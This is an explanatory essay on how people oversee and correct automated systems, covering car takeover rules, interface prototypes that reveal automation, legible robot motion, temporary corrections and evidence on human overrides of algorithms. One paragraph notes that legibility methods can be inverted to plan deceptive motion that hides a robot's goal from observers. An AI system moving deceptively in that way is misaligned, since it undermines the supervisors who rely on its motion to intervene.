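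Even a deliberate input only begins a takeover. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of level 2 cars on real roads. They examined 6,206 in which the driver stayed in lane or kept following the car ahead, leaving out planned turns, lane changes and stops at lights. In 65.6% of those that involved braking or steering, the driver began to intervene while the automation was still active.

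Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation disengaged. They compared the shortest *time to collision* (the gap divided by the closing speed) in the five seconds before disengagement with the shortest in the five seconds after. In 78.5% of cases, this minimum was lower after the driver took over. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

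The danger often peaks after the driver has taken control, so the response time in the calculation has to run until the car is out of danger. Wang and Zhou therefore recommend that cars continue to assess the risk of a collision after the automation disengages. Automatic emergency braking, for example, should stay active. The later peak does not mean that the drivers made things worse, because the gap was already shrinking, brakes take time to reduce speed, and nobody knows what the automation would have done if the driver had left it on.

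These drivers were supposed to be watching the road the whole time. Drivers of level 3 cars may be reading when the request to take over comes, and would also have to work out again what the traffic around them is doing.

### When nobody takes over

UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, sets takeover rules for cars that keep their lane and speed on motorway-type roads without constant supervision. It originally limited them to 60 km/h, but since January 2023 it has allowed speeds up to 130 km/h and automated lane changes. The car must check that the driver is in the seat, belted and available to take over.

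When the car needs the driver to take back control, it issues a request called a *transition demand* and keeps driving while it waits. It has to escalate the warning within four seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the car begins a *minimum-risk manoeuvre*, turning on its hazard lights and slowing down, normally to a stop. The manoeuvre may not begin until 10 seconds after the demand, unless a severe failure requires it sooner. The car normally brakes at no more than 4 metres per second squared, which is gentle enough for traffic behind to react.

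At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in 10 seconds and another 160 or so while it brakes to a stop. If nobody answers the demand to take over, the car travels more than half a kilometre before stopping, compared with about 200 metres at 60 km/h. Allowing for this distance is feasible when the car is approaching something predictable, such as the end of the motorway, and the regulation requires the demand to start early enough for the car to stop before reaching it.

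The driver is a backup for the system's foreseeable limits. If an object falls off a lorry 80 metres ahead, however, a transition demand could not give the driver enough time to take over, so the regulation requires the car to brake or swerve by itself when a collision is imminent.

The UN has since addressed supervision too. Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers level 2 systems, whose drivers remain responsible for driving. The car must monitor whether the driver is paying attention, escalate its warnings if not, and eventually stop if the driver does not respond. These measures are meant to keep the driver ready before anything goes wrong, whereas a transition demand tests readiness when the driver already needs to take over. UN negotiators have also developed broader rules for automated driving, including for vehicles with no driver available to take over. These rules rely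 heavily on a *safety case*, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough.

### Automatic safe states

A minimum-risk manoeuvre replaces a fast human reaction with an automatic one. It is meant to bring the system to a *safe state*, where it can remain without endangering anyone while people work out what to do. To reach that state, a saw or a conveyor belt only has to stop.

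Bainbridge's advice depends on how fast the failure develops and how much it costs to stop the process. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically. If the process can safely run on for several minutes, an operator can diagnose the fault and shut it down by hand. When there is less time, operators may be able to "buy time" with responses they have practised until they can do them without thinking. Failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning, as in some nuclear reactors, need a reliable automatic response. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, Bainbridge thought the plant should not be built.

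An aircraft in flight cannot simply stop, so the crew or the automation has to stabilise it. A car is somewhere in between, because stopping protects it from whatever is ahead but may expose it to the traffic behind. Suppose a car has stopped in a motorway lane just beyond a bend, and a driver approaching at 130 km/h first sees it from 150 metres away. If that driver takes two seconds to start braking, only about 78 metres remain, and stopping in that distance requires braking at more than 8 metres per second squared, close to the limit on a dry road. In rain the driver would probably hit the stopped car or have to swerve.

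Moving to the hard shoulder is usually better than stopping in the lane, but the car then has to steer, check for traffic and detect what is around it, perhaps with a failing sensor. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco was trying to pull over after misjudging the collision. An automatic safe state avoids the delay of waiting for a human to respond, but it still depends on the system assessing its situation correctly.

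Slowing down without stopping is often a good compromise. If a car detects a closed lane 500 metres ahead, the driver has about 14 seconds to take over at 130 km/h but 30 seconds at 60 km/h. Slowing down while issuing the transition demand gives the driver some of that extra time and avoids leaving a stationary car in the lane. However, the car must detect early enough that the driver will need to take over, and traffic behind must be able to slow down with it.

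## Designs that show what a system is doing and will do next

Designers can save supervisors time by making a system's actions easier to follow. The timing of the information matters as well as its content. A supervisor who learns of an action beforehand can prevent it, and one who learns of it while it is happening may still interrupt it. One who learns of it afterwards can only try to reverse it and keep it from happening again.

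### Before an action

Feedforward shows people what an action will do before they take it. The shape of a light switch shows that people can press it, but six identical switches by the door of a lecture hall do not show which lights each one works. A small plan of the room beside the switches would show this. Similarly, a clear label on the McCain's red button might have corrected the sailors who were wrong about where it would transfer control of the steering.

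Jo Vermeulen and colleagues at Hasselt University in Belgium built the Feedforward Torch, a hand-held device that adds such information to existing controls. It combined a smartphone, a small projector and a laser pointer. When a user pointed it at a light switch, it projected a plan of the room showing which lights the switch would turn on. The prototype could not recognise objects, so an experimenter stood behind the user and chose each picture on a second phone, without telling the user.

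Seven people tried the torch on three tasks with unfamiliar equipment. They had to turn on a classroom television whose power ran through a timer, add 10 euros to a contactless payment card at a terminal that also needed their bank card, and prepare a lecture hall for a talk. All seven completed the tasks, and several said they could not have done so without the torch or help from the experimenters. They preferred pictures to text and liked animations for effects that happened later or out of sight, such as a projection screen coming down. But nobody attempted the tasks without the torch, so how much it helped is unknown.

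The torch also depends on a person who is about to do something and wonders what will happen. When an autonomous system is about to act, nobody has a reason to point the torch, so the system has to offer the information itself. A panel by the window might show that the blinds will close in two minutes. This is useful to someone reading in the sunlight, but a house that announced every such action would soon become tiresome.

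### While an action is under way

Software often finishes an action before anyone could react, so slow-motion feedback, another idea from the Hasselt group, postpones the end while showing what is happening. Suppose an action would normally end at time t₁, and the first sign of it appears at tₓ. A person then has t₁ − tₓ to step in. If the system postpones the end to t₂, they have

t₂ − tₓ

Suppose a system turns off the lights in a room over half a second, and the first visible sign comes after 0.2 seconds. The occupants then have 0.3 seconds to object, which is too short. If the lights fade over five seconds and the first sign still comes after 0.2 seconds, they have 4.8 seconds. The extra time is useful only with that early sign, because occupants can't object in time if the system waits five seconds without warning and then switches off the lights.

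Gmail lets people undo sending an email by holding the message for 5 to 30 seconds after reporting that it has been sent. When someone walked up to Range, an experimental electronic whiteboard, it slowly moved its contents to the edges to make room for writing. A person who did not want this could grab the contents and pull them back, without having to find a separate control.

The Hasselt group's own example was the Visible Computer, which projected a room's automation onto its walls, with an icon for every sensor and device. When a film began to play, an animated line moved across the wall from the screen to the lamps, with a label explaining that the lights would go off. The lights dimmed only when the line reached them. Anyone in the room could say "cancel", and an animation then showed a microphone turning round and shooting the light's icon.

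Five people from the laboratory tested it in a room set up as a museum. They started a film that dimmed the lights, found a way to turn the lights back on, and walked up to a display case whose camera controlled the lighting. After each task they explained on paper how the devices were connected. Four, including a historian with no programming experience, gave correct explanations for all three tasks. Some missed part of an animation because it began behind them, and several had trouble with the cancel command.

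The study gives modest evidence that people could follow the lines, but little evidence about intervention. Participants' task was to bring the lights back after they had gone out, so the study did not test whether anyone could stop an action in time. An experimenter also stood in for the speech recognition, which would make mistakes in a real room, especially with a film playing.

Slow motion does not suit urgent actions, such as emergency braking. It can also irritate people in ordinary use, since someone who walks into a dark room wants light at once. A designer could make lights come on immediately but go out slowly, because turning a light on by mistake usually does little harm, while turning one off may leave a person on the stairs in the dark.

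### After an action

When nobody notices an action in time, people need to find out what caused it before they can prevent it from happening again. PervasiveCrystal, a third Hasselt prototype, let them choose questions such as "Why did the lights go out?" from a menu on a small portable computer. For example, a museum visitor might wave at a display, which starts a film and darkens the room. The program would show that the lights went out because a film started and, below that, that the film started because a camera detected movement. One button would turn the lights back on, and another would open the full lighting controls.

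The program could answer because the room ran on explicit rules. Each rule had a triggering event, an action and sometimes a condition, and many also had an opposite action that would undo the first. Developers marked which events each action might cause. To explain why the lights went out, the program looked for a recent action that could have turned them off, found the event that had triggered it, and repeated the search from there. It also recorded what people did through its control panels, so it could tell them when they had caused a change themselves.

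Explaining why something did *not* happen is harder. The answer is simple if a rule was triggered but its condition was false. But if the triggering event never occurred, the program could only list every rule that might have produced the expected result. In a house with hundreds of rules, the list could be too long to help.

Five colleagues from the laboratory tried PervasiveCrystal in sessions of about 50 minutes. All of them found the causes of events in the three tasks, which involved music and films that started or stopped by themselves. Three changed the room's behaviour without help, and two needed hints. The buttons were originally labelled "undo" and "do", and people could not predict what pressing them would do. The developers later replaced these labels with ones such as "Turn on lights", in effect adding feedforward to an explanation.

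The test was weak because it had only five participants, who worked in the same laboratory as the designers and were mostly computer scientists. A greater obstacle to using the method now is that it needs a list of rules, which a house controlled by a learned model may not have. The model's own explanation may be fluent and plausible without describing the actual cause. One remedy is to record sensor readings and commands outside the model, so that people can at least check the explanation against them.

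### Controls that move by themselves

The Hasselt prototypes put their information on walls and screens, but Goedicke and colleagues would put it in the control itself. In what they call *physically stateful interfaces*, a motor or other mechanism changes a button, switch or knob to match what the system is doing, and people can still operate it by hand. Some sound engineers already use such controls. When an automated mixing desk changes the volume of a track, the track's slider moves, so the engineer can see and feel its new position.

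The simplest example is a light switch. In an ordinary automated house, software may turn on the hall light while the wall switch stays at "off", so the occupant has to press the switch twice or look for an app. With the new design, the switch flips to "on" when the software turns on the light, and the occupant can press it back as usual. This narrows both the gulf of evaluation and the gulf of execution. But the switch should follow the lamp's actual state, or it could mislead the occupant as the indicator light at Three Mile Island misled the operators.

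Goedicke and colleagues describe three kinds of behaviour, which carry quite different risks if the system has misjudged the situation.

| What the control does | Example | If the system is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Changes position or resets itself | A light switch flips when the automation turns on the light | The occupant flips it back |
| Resists or hides | A button that lowers a convertible's roof retracts when the car is in gear or moving | The owner of a parked car cannot lower the roof |
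| Rises or comes out of hiding | A cover opens over an emergency stop as a chemical plant nears its limits | The cover stays closed when workers need the stop |

In the chemical plant example, the button's cover is closed while temperature and pressure are normal. If they become unstable but remain within safe limits, the system opens the cover and makes the button more prominent. The operators can see that the system is uncertain, and they decide whether to stop the process. The signal is hard to overlook among screens full of numbers, and it draws attention to the control the operators may need.

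But if a temperature sensor sticks at a normal reading while the plant overheats, the cover over the emergency stop button stays closed, and a worker who smells smoke has to get past it. The rule is that an emergency stop must always be available, so the cover must at least open easily by hand. Even then, workers may come to treat a closed cover as a sign that all is well. A ring that lights up around an uncovered button could give the same warning without blocking the button, though a dark ring might also reassure people falsely.

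People also need a way to override controls that resist being used. In another example, a button that connects a generator to the power grid becomes easier to press as the generator's rhythm comes to match the grid's. Goedicke and colleagues allow for controls that block an action completely and for ones that give way to extra force. Giving way seems the better default, because the person may know that the sensor is faulty. Complete blocking is easier to defend for an action that could cause immediate harm, such as opening a lift door between floors, but a stop control should never be blocked.

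Nobody has yet shown that these controls help people intervene. Goedicke and colleagues have built early prototypes, including a push-button that can release itself and resist being pressed, but they say the mechanism must be more robust before anyone can establish how well it works. Motors also add cost and parts that break. A light switch needs little proof that the idea works, since at worst it ends up in the wrong position, but the emergency-stop cover should have to pass tests with faulty sensors before anyone installs it.

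### Motion that reveals a goal

People can learn something about a robot's goal from the way it moves, so it does not always need a separate display. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) call motion *predictable* if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect, and *legible* if an observer who does not know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently.

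Suppose a robot reaches for one of two cups that stand close together. The most predictable path is usually a straight line, but the straight lines to the two cups look much the same at first. If the robot swings its hand out to the left on the way to the left cup, the path is less predictable, but an observer can tell sooner which cup it will take. That gives someone who wanted the other cup more time to object.

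The mathematics assumes that observers expect robots to move efficiently. An observer who has seen part of a path compares the possible goals by asking how much of a detour the path would be for each. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, give a formula that in simplified form is

P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(goal) × exp(−detour)

Here P(goal) is how likely the goal seemed before the robot moved. The detour is the cost of the path so far, plus the lowest cost of reaching the goal from there, minus the lowest cost of going directly from the start to the goal. Cost can be the length of the path.

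Suppose two cups are each 50 cm from the hand, about 28 cm apart, and seem equally likely at first. Suppose also that we choose a scale on which every 5 cm of detour halves a goal's weight. Two seconds into a five-second reach, a hand moving straight to the left cup has travelled 20 cm. If it then went to the right cup, it would travel 55 cm in total, a detour of 5 cm. The left cup therefore has a weight of 1 and the right cup a weight of 1/2, so the probability of the left cup is 1 ÷ 1.5, or 67%.

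When the hand swings out to the left, its whole path, measured at the same moment, would be 55 cm if it finished at the left cup and 65 cm if it finished at the right. The detours are 5 and 15 cm, which give weights of 1/2 and 1/8 and a probability of 80% for the left cup. The left cup is more likely because the swing is a much smaller detour on the way there.

The legibility score is the average probability that the observer gives to the true goal during the movement, with more weight on the early part:

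legibility = ∫ f(t) × P(true goal | path up to t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

A simple choice for the weight f(t) is the time remaining. Checking the example once a second gives a rough version of the average.

| Time | Weight | Straight path | Curved path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 4 | 57% | 65% |
| 2 seconds | 3 | 67% | 80% |
| 3 seconds | 2 | 80% | 86% |
| 4 seconds | 1 | 92% | 93% |
| Weighted average | | 68% | 77% |

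Most of the curved path's advantage comes in the first two seconds, when an intervention is most useful. By the fourth second both paths are clear, but the hand has almost reached the cup.

Dragan and colleagues tested the distinction between legible and predictable paths with videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human arm, each heading for one of two objects. Of the 432 people they recruited online, some described the path they expected and rated how well the video matched it, and others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. On a score that rewarded early correct answers, the legible paths averaged 6.75 and the predictable ones 5.73, while random guessing would have scored 2.5. The effect was real but small, and the choice of path explained about 2% of the variation in scores.

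The straight path matched people's expectations better for the dot and the human, but not for HERB. When the researchers asked five more people how HERB would reach for the object, each described a different path. One thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. The formula depends on knowing what observers consider efficient, and they may not agree when the robot is unfamiliar.

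In a further experiment with 297 usable responses, exaggerating the curve of the dot's path made its goal clearer up to a point, then stopped helping. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a path. Those who saw the most exaggerated curve were less confident about the goal than those who saw a moderate one, and more inclined to think the dot was heading for neither object. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit how far a path may depart from the expected one.

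*Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) found that legible motion also improved performance and made the work more fluent when people did a physical task with a robot instead of watching a video. But the motion has to convey the right information. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026), 45 people repeatedly passed a robot in a hallway. With the best method, in which the robot exaggerated the side on which it would pass, a comfortable gap was assured 1.63 seconds before the closest approach. When the robot's motion emphasised its destination, the gap was assured only 0.08 seconds before, no better than with motion that was not designed to be legible.

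This makes sense, because a robot's destination in a hallway is fairly obvious, but a person walking towards it needs to know whether to step left or right. The benefit was visible in how people walked, but when Goyal and colleagues asked participants whether they could quickly tell where the robot was going, the answers did not differ clearly between methods. Another 45 people passed the robot while listening to a recording and answering questions on a phone. They still walked more smoothly with legible motion, although only one of the two methods gave a statistically clear improvement.

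Legible motion is most directly useful for intervention when a person and a robot share control. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied robot arms meant to help people with motor impairments. The user pushes a joystick, and the robot guesses which object they want and blends its own command with theirs. If the guess is wrong, the user needs to notice before the arm has gone far. In a simulation with 20 people, the researchers paused each trial halfway and asked which of two goals the robot had inferred. Participants were right 54% of the time with ordinary assistance, which is close to chance, and 96% and 99% of the time with two levels of legible assistance.

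Fifteen people then used a real arm to reach for one of two boxes 8 cm apart. Legible assistance reduced their joystick effort by 27% but made the task 12% longer, from about 10 seconds to 11. Effort fell because people could let go of the joystick once they saw that the robot had identified the box they wanted. This is desirable when the robot is right, but Liu and colleagues did not test a robot with high confidence in the wrong box. They warn that its clear, forceful movement could be harder to ignore. Since their system also gives the robot more control as its confidence rises, a user might see the mistake sooner but have to push harder to correct it.

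Methods for making a robot's motion reveal its goal can also be used to hide that goal. Dragan's thesis extends the mathematics to deception, and *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) covers motion planned to be legible or illegible when several people are watching. People who rely on motion as a signal are therefore assuming that the designers chose to make it show the robot's real goal, although a warehouse robot has no obvious reason to mislead its supervisors.

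### Showing where sensing ends

Besides showing what a system is doing, a design can show where the system stops working well. Matthew Chalmers and colleagues at the University of Glasgow developed this approach, called *seamful design*, in the early 2000s. A seam is a gap or boundary in the technology, such as the edge of a wireless network or a street where tall buildings block satellite signals. Engineers usually try to hide seams, but Chalmers and colleagues proposed showing some of them so that people could take them into account. They drew on Weiser, who had spoken of systems with "beautiful seams".

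They demonstrated the idea with a game called Treasure, in which players carried hand-held computers through a city and collected virtual coins. Many coins lay outside the range of the wireless network, but players had to go back into range to bank them. The computers displayed a map of the coverage, so players learned to use its gaps, normally a technical nuisance, in their tactics.

Chalmers and his colleague Ian MacColl distinguished four ways to present uncertain information. A pessimistic display shows only information known to be correct, and an optimistic one shows everything as if it were correct. A cautious display shows the uncertainty, as phone maps do when they draw a circle around the user's estimated position. An opportunistic design uses the uncertainty, as Treasure did.

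The learning thermostat that classed a house as empty while its owner worked in a back room was optimistic in this sense. A cautious version could have displayed "No movement in the hall since 12:10; other rooms not covered". The owner would then have known why the house was getting hot and that walking into the hall might fix it. He might also have avoided spending six hours walking past the sensor to check.

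People are less certain to use such information at home. Players study coverage because it helps them win, but few people want to learn the range of a motion sensor. Some seams are also sensitive, since a map of a security camera's blind spots would help a burglar as well as a guest who wants privacy. The best seams to show are probably those that affect what a person should do next, and the best time to show them is when they matter. For instance, before a car has to signal the driver to take over, it could warn that it cannot detect the lane markings.

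### When showing more does not help

Displays that show too much take up the attention they are meant to save. One participant in the Visible Computer study was confused because the wall even showed that her own touch had started the film. In the PervasiveCrystal study, a motion sensor fired so often that the menu filled with nearly identical questions, and people struggled to find the one they wanted. The designers suggested grouping these questions, for example into a single question about a film that had stopped ten times in twenty seconds. Grouping reduces repetition, but it can hide an event that differs from the rest.

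A detailed display can falsely reassure people even if everything on it is true. The Visible Computer showed only the devices listed in its configuration file. If someone installed another camera without adding it to the file, the wall would show icons for the other devices but not for the new camera. Visitors would have good reason to think they knew what was recording them, whereas in a room with no display they might have wondered.

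Explanations can also mislead users. PervasiveCrystal could not trace events between devices with certainty, so it looked for causes within a one-second window. Suppose a timer switches off the lights half a second after a film starts. The program might identify the film as the cause. If the user then deleted the rule about films, the timer would still switch off the lights the next evening. Listing both possible causes would be less satisfying but more useful.

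People may also understand a system perfectly and still have no way to change what it does. The Hasselt group worked with colleagues in London on Proxemic Flow, a floor of coloured lights in front of a large interactive screen. It put a glowing halo under each person the sensors were tracking and marked the area in which the screen would respond. The lights showed people more clearly than most cameras do whether the system was tracking them. But people had no command to stop the tracking and could only walk out of the area. Leaving is a reasonable option in front of an advertising screen, but not for someone who has to cross the same lobby every day to get to work.

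Even a display with a control beside it may not be enough. In PervasiveCrystal, the button that turned the lights back on reversed one action but left the rule in place, so the lights would go out again at the next film. The visitor would know why, but would have to press the button each time.

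## Correcting a system without switching it off

A stop button ends a system's useful work along with the unwanted action, and somebody then has to restart the system. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues that people therefore avoid the button. If a restart is slow or expensive, they let the process run or work around it in ways their employer has not approved.

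Their reluctance can be rational. Suppose restarting a production line takes an hour, and an undetected fault would waste five hours. Stopping the line then saves time on average only if the chance of a fault is above 20%. If the worker could pause and resume the line with a loss of only three minutes, pausing would save time at any chance above 1%. An emergency stop is still necessary where somebody could get hurt, but most changes people want to make to an automated system are more minor.

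### Corrections that end by themselves

Schmidt and Herrmann (2017), in *Intervention User Interfaces*, proposed a kind of interface for these smaller changes. It unobtrusively keeps people aware of what automated processes are doing, suggests ways to intervene, and lets them change a running process with immediate effect. Schmidt and Herrmann use "intervention" narrowly, to mean an exceptional change to a process that otherwise runs without help. Under their six design principles, the system should behave predictably, show people their options, let them try an intervention safely, make both its actions and theirs easy to reverse, demand little attention, and make clear who controls what.

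Schmidt and Herrmann's example of a failure is a truck braking system that keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. When a car joins the motorway and pulls in close, the system may brake unnecessarily, so some drivers switch it off and forget to switch it on again. Schmidt and Herrmann say that this regularly causes accidents, though they give no figures. The alternative is a button that pauses the system for a preset time, after which it switches back on and signals that it has done so. A driver who pauses it for one minute at each of ten junctions is without it for ten minutes a day, compared with four hours for a driver who switches it off halfway through an eight-hour shift and forgets about it.

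Herrmann calls the general property *intervenability*. A correction changes how the system behaves for a limited time or in a single case, and people can see when normal operation resumes. The result may last, as when a car stays where someone parked it, but the system returns to its usual settings. Many central heating systems have a simple version, a "party button" that keeps the house warm for one night. The learning thermostat that made a temporary change for a daughter's visit permanent had no such limit.

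Herrmann, Lentzsch and Degeling (2019), in *Intervention and EUD*, say a designer has to specify the *scope* of a correction and its *resumption condition*, which determines when the automation takes over again. (EUD is end-user development, in which people without programming training adapt their own software.) They describe a fall detector under the carpet in an older person's home. When the grandchildren come to play on the floor, somebody switches it off to avoid false alarms. If nobody switches it back on, a real fall may go unnoticed.

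A timer would be a crude solution. If it pauses the detector for two hours and the children leave after one, the grandparent is unprotected for an hour, and if they stay for three, the false alarms start again. Herrmann and colleagues prefer that the detector resume when the person is alone. This is better, but the system then has to detect that the visitors have gone, which may be harder than detecting a fall.

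The return to automation can also confuse people. Schmidt and Herrmann ask what it should mean when someone in a self-driving car presses the accelerator and then lets go. The person may want to slow down or to let the car choose its own speed again. Mode confusion can result unless the car shows which meaning it has adopted.

A more serious objection comes from the Boeing 737 MAX, where the pilots' thumb switch corrected the system only temporarily. The system then resumed automatically, which was the wrong design because the sensor reading was still false. A correction that expires suits a sound system in unusual circumstances. If the system is faulty, people need to be able to stop it from resuming, and they may not know at first which situation they are in. An interface should therefore let them extend a correction indefinitely and clearly remind them that it is still in force.

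### Six levels of correction

Pausing is only one way to correct a system. Herrmann distinguishes six levels, ordered by how much planning they require, and applies them to both continuously controlled processes and single decisions.

Parking a car illustrates continuous control. A driver who parks by hand checks and corrects the car's movement every 100 to 500 milliseconds, whereas one with automatic parking only chooses a space and starts the manoeuvre. An alert from maintenance software illustrates a single decision. The software has inferred from pressure fluctuations that a pump needs replacing. Herrmann supplies the parking examples at levels 1 to 3 and the pump examples at levels 1, 3 and 4. The other examples are modelled on Herrmann's.

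| Level | What the person does | Automatic parking | Pump alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pauses the process or rejects the decision for now | Halts the car until a group of children has passed | Ignores the alert, with a spare pump ready |
| 2 | Takes detailed control or changes the decision | Parks by hand to keep off the soil around a tree | Orders a repair instead of a new pump |
| 3 | Changes data, a threshold or a rule for this case | Tells the car to change direction further from the tree | Raises the limit for acceptable fluctuations |
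| 4 | Makes a change in order to learn from it | Tries a wider margin to see if the car still fits | Checks whether the higher limit would have missed past failures |
| 5 | Sets a temporary change for later | Rules out one space during next week's roadworks | Raises the limit for next week's cleaning |
| 6 | Makes a change that affects linked processes | Delays parking, knowing the car will miss its charging slot | Postpones the work, knowing the repair crew's schedule will change |

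The third level seems the most neglected. A driver who only wants the car to avoid a tree doesn't want to park, and telling the car to keep its distance would solve the problem with less work than taking the wheel. But the driver needs to know why the car is heading for the tree. If the cause is a dirty camera, that instruction may not help.

Herrmann derived the levels from a psychological theory of how people plan and regulate their actions, and did not test them. Their order is doubtful in places. Parking by hand in a tight space can take more effort than changing a margin, and a person who has to take over a moving car at level 2 may not be ready or have enough time. Experimenting at level 4 is reasonable with a pump that has a spare, but much less so with a fall detector.

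People also need permission to reject a system's advice. An operator who ignores the alert may get the blame if the pump fails, whereas nobody gets into trouble for replacing a pump that would have lasted another year. Herrmann expects many employees to reject the advice only if their organisation backs them.

### When to act, ask or do nothing

How often people have to correct a system depends partly on when it acts without asking. Bellotti and Edwards gave three rules for deciding when it should. If there is only slight doubt about what a person wants, the system should act and offer an effective way to correct the action. If there is significant doubt, it should ask the person to confirm the action first. If it has no real basis for a guess, it should offer a choice of actions. They complained that Microsoft Word's automatic corrections ignored the second and third rules and were hard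 to stop or reverse when wrong.

The rules do not specify where slight doubt ends and significant doubt begins. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), published two years earlier, Horvitz described a way to calculate that threshold. His example was LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read each email its user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It had learned from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. Based on its estimate, LookOut opened the calendar and drafted an appointment, asked whether the user wanted one, or did nothing, whichever had the highest expected utility.

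A version with costs in place of utilities shows how the rule works. Let p be the probability that the person wants the action. Taking a wanted action costs nothing, and neither does leaving an unwanted one alone. A missed action costs 2, a question costs 0.5 whatever the answer, and a wrong action costs C. The expected costs are then:

- acting: (1 − p) × C
- asking: 0.5
- doing nothing: 2p

Acting has a lower expected loss than asking if p, the probability that the action is right, is above 1 − 0.5/C, where C is the loss from a wrong action. Doing nothing has a lower expected loss than asking if p is below 25%. If C is 10, the system should act without asking only when p is above 95%. If an easy override reduced C to 2, because the person could reverse the action before it did much harm, the threshold would fall to 75%.

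| Cost of a wrong action | Do nothing | Ask | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Below 25% | 25% to 95% | Above 95% |
| 2 | Below 25% | 25% to 75% | Above 75% |
| 0.5 | Below 20% | Never | Above 20% |

In the last row, a mistake costs no more than a question, so there is no point in asking.

A system that is 90% sure should act if people can easily override it and ask first if they can't. If a manufacturer moves the cancel button into a submenu, the software should therefore ask more often, but it will do so only if somebody remembers to raise the confidence thresholds for acting.

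The override reduces the harm from a mistake only when someone notices it. If a wrong action does 2 units of harm when people notice it and 10 when they don't, and they notice half of these actions, the average harm is 6 and the threshold for acting is about 92%. If people use an excellent override only half the time they need it, the system is justified in acting only slightly more boldly than with no override.

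The rule also relies on the system's estimate of p. Suppose software reports 96% confidence but is right only 80% of the time in such cases. If a wrong action carries a penalty of 10, the calculated average penalty for acting is 0.4, slightly less than the 0.5 for asking. The true average is 2, four times the penalty for asking.

Horvitz recognised that how much a mistake matters depends on the circumstances. An unwanted action is more disruptive when the user is concentrating on something else, and a missed one matters more when the user is in a hurry. Questions also become more burdensome as they multiply, which is a particular difficulty with approval prompts in AI agents. LookOut let users set the two thresholds themselves. It could also do part of a task when it had too little information to finish it. If it could not work out the day of a meeting, it displayed the likely week and left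 the rest to the user. It withdrew if the user ignored its question.

The two approaches mostly agree, but they seem to conflict when the system has very little information. Bellotti and Edwards would have it offer choices, while in the example above it does nothing. The right response depends on whether the system is unsure that anyone wants a change or unsure which change they want. If it estimates a 10% chance that somebody wants the blinds down, it should leave them as they are. If somebody has said "make it nicer in here", they want a change but the system can't tell which one, so a short list of options is more useful than doing nothing.

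### Corrections that recur or affect other people

An occasional correction suggests that the situation was unusual, but if people make the same correction every day, the system probably needs changing. Herrmann compares this to an office coffee machine with a knob that adds water to a single cup. The next person still gets the standard amount, but if almost everybody turns the knob, somebody should change the standard. Similarly, if truck drivers pause the braking system at every motorway junction, its makers could use map data to pause it there automatically, with a clear warning in the cab.

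Learning from corrections requires a record of them, preferably with people's reasons. The system can suggest a permanent change or retrain itself on the record, but Herrmann would leave the final decision to people and generally involve an expert. That seems wise, because people can repeatedly make the same mistaken correction, and a system that learned from it automatically would make the mistake permanent. The record also creates a privacy risk. Herrmann and colleagues point out that a decision to withhold or delete certain data may reveal more than ordinary use does.

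Even a brief correction can affect people who had no part in it. Suppose the blinds in a house rise at eight every morning, and a teenager who wants to sleep keeps them down until two in the afternoon. If the correction covers the whole house, everyone who relies on daylight to wake up will oversleep. Limiting it to one bedroom solves the problem. When a correction can't be limited like this, Herrmann and colleagues want other residents to be able to see it and sometimes change it. The crew of the McCain would also have benefited from being able to see such a change when one sailor pressed a button that took the steering from another.

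Linked processes may include people outside the building. In another of their examples, a fall alarm calls a contracted service that takes the resident to a doctor every time, because the provider is worried about liability. The resident can cancel a false alarm by entering a five-digit code within a minute, but only once an hour. The resident can also open a video link so that staff can see that all is well, or ask a relative to enter the code within five to ten minutes. Each option gives up some privacy or speed for more certainty that the resident is not hurt.

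### How often overrides help

People also override decisions that were right. The best evidence comes from courts, where judges can override an algorithm's recommendation. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail decisions and found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' override decisions were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

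These figures show that some judges use the right to override much better than others. They don't mean that nine in ten overrides were harmful, because they are shares of judges, not of overrides. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, reports that judges in one trial followed the recommendations 70% of the time. It also cites a study of sentencing in which a defendant's age, employment, marital status and race predicted departures from the algorithm's advice, which suggests that some overrides introduce bias.

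*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) similarly concludes from the wider research that letting people override algorithms mostly does not improve outcomes, and that explanations don't help people use the predictions better. Field studies in business are a little more encouraging. According to *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (2022), human analysts were more likely to override an AI recommendation when it was wrong, and people's adjustments can improve a forecast when they have information the algorithm lacks.

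A supervisor who is more likely to override wrong decisions than right ones can still make a system less accurate. Suppose a system makes 100 yes-or-no decisions and gets 90 right. A supervisor overrides 60% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. This corrects six mistakes and introduces nine, so accuracy falls from 90% to 87%. To break even, the supervisor would have to be nine times as likely to override a wrong decision as a right one. For a system that is right 99% of the time, the ratio rises to 99.

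This is a strong argument against routinely second-guessing accurate systems, but a weaker one against keeping an override available, because some mistakes do more harm than others. If each corrected mistake prevents 10 units of harm and each needless override causes 1, the same supervisor prevents 51 more units than they cause. Limiting overrides in time and scope reduces the harm from needless ones, which is a good reason to prefer temporary corrections when possible.

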